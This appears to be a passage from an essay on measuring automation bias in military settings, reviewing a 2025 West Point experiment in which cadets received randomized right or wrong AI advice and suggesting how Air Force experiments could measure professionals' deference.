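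If an army publishes which errors a headquarters tends to miss, an enemy could try to cause them. The US government keeps the target scores for airport screeners secret, and GAO left the test results out of its report because of concerns about their sensitivity and reliability. An army could publish its study design, the number of teams and the overall acceptance rates, and classify the details of the errors. Outsiders could then see how often officers followed bad advice without learning which errors they tend to miss.

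### What the West Point experiment already did

A published military study that Kahn and colleagues ran at West Point in May 2025 has several of these features. The researchers recorded a judgment before giving advice and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. They combined this with the two kinds of adviser and the two descriptions of its testing to make eight conditions, and added a ninth with no advice.

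After the practice rounds, each cadet faced five easier rounds and five harder ones. In some of the harder rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the three features that distinguished friendly from hostile aircraft, so nobody could be sure of the answer. They left the harder rounds out of the analysis of automation bias. This was sensible, because a cadet who followed wrong advice in those rounds might have had no way to check it.

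The cadets' low error rate is based on 20 occasions when they switched to a wrong answer that an AI had recommended. Their adjusted rate is 8.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish them from the public, whose interval is 15.0 to 21.3 percent, but it would not be precise enough to compare obvious errors with plausible ones among the cadets.

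Cadets in the condition without advice had no chance to reconsider their answers, so it was not a full unaided baseline. People sometimes correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one when they take a second look. If these cadets had also been able to revise their answers, the researchers could have subtracted those changes from the ones that followed advice.

The cadets also worked alone, and no enemy was trying to mislead the AI. The Air Force's experiments that year already had other parts of the design. The DASH crews worked both with and without software, and the operators in Experiment 3 made plans that the Air Force could compare with the AI's. If the Air Force had also recorded its operators' first choices and randomly assigned a few wrong recommendations, as the West Point team did, it could have measured deference among professionals at little extra cost.
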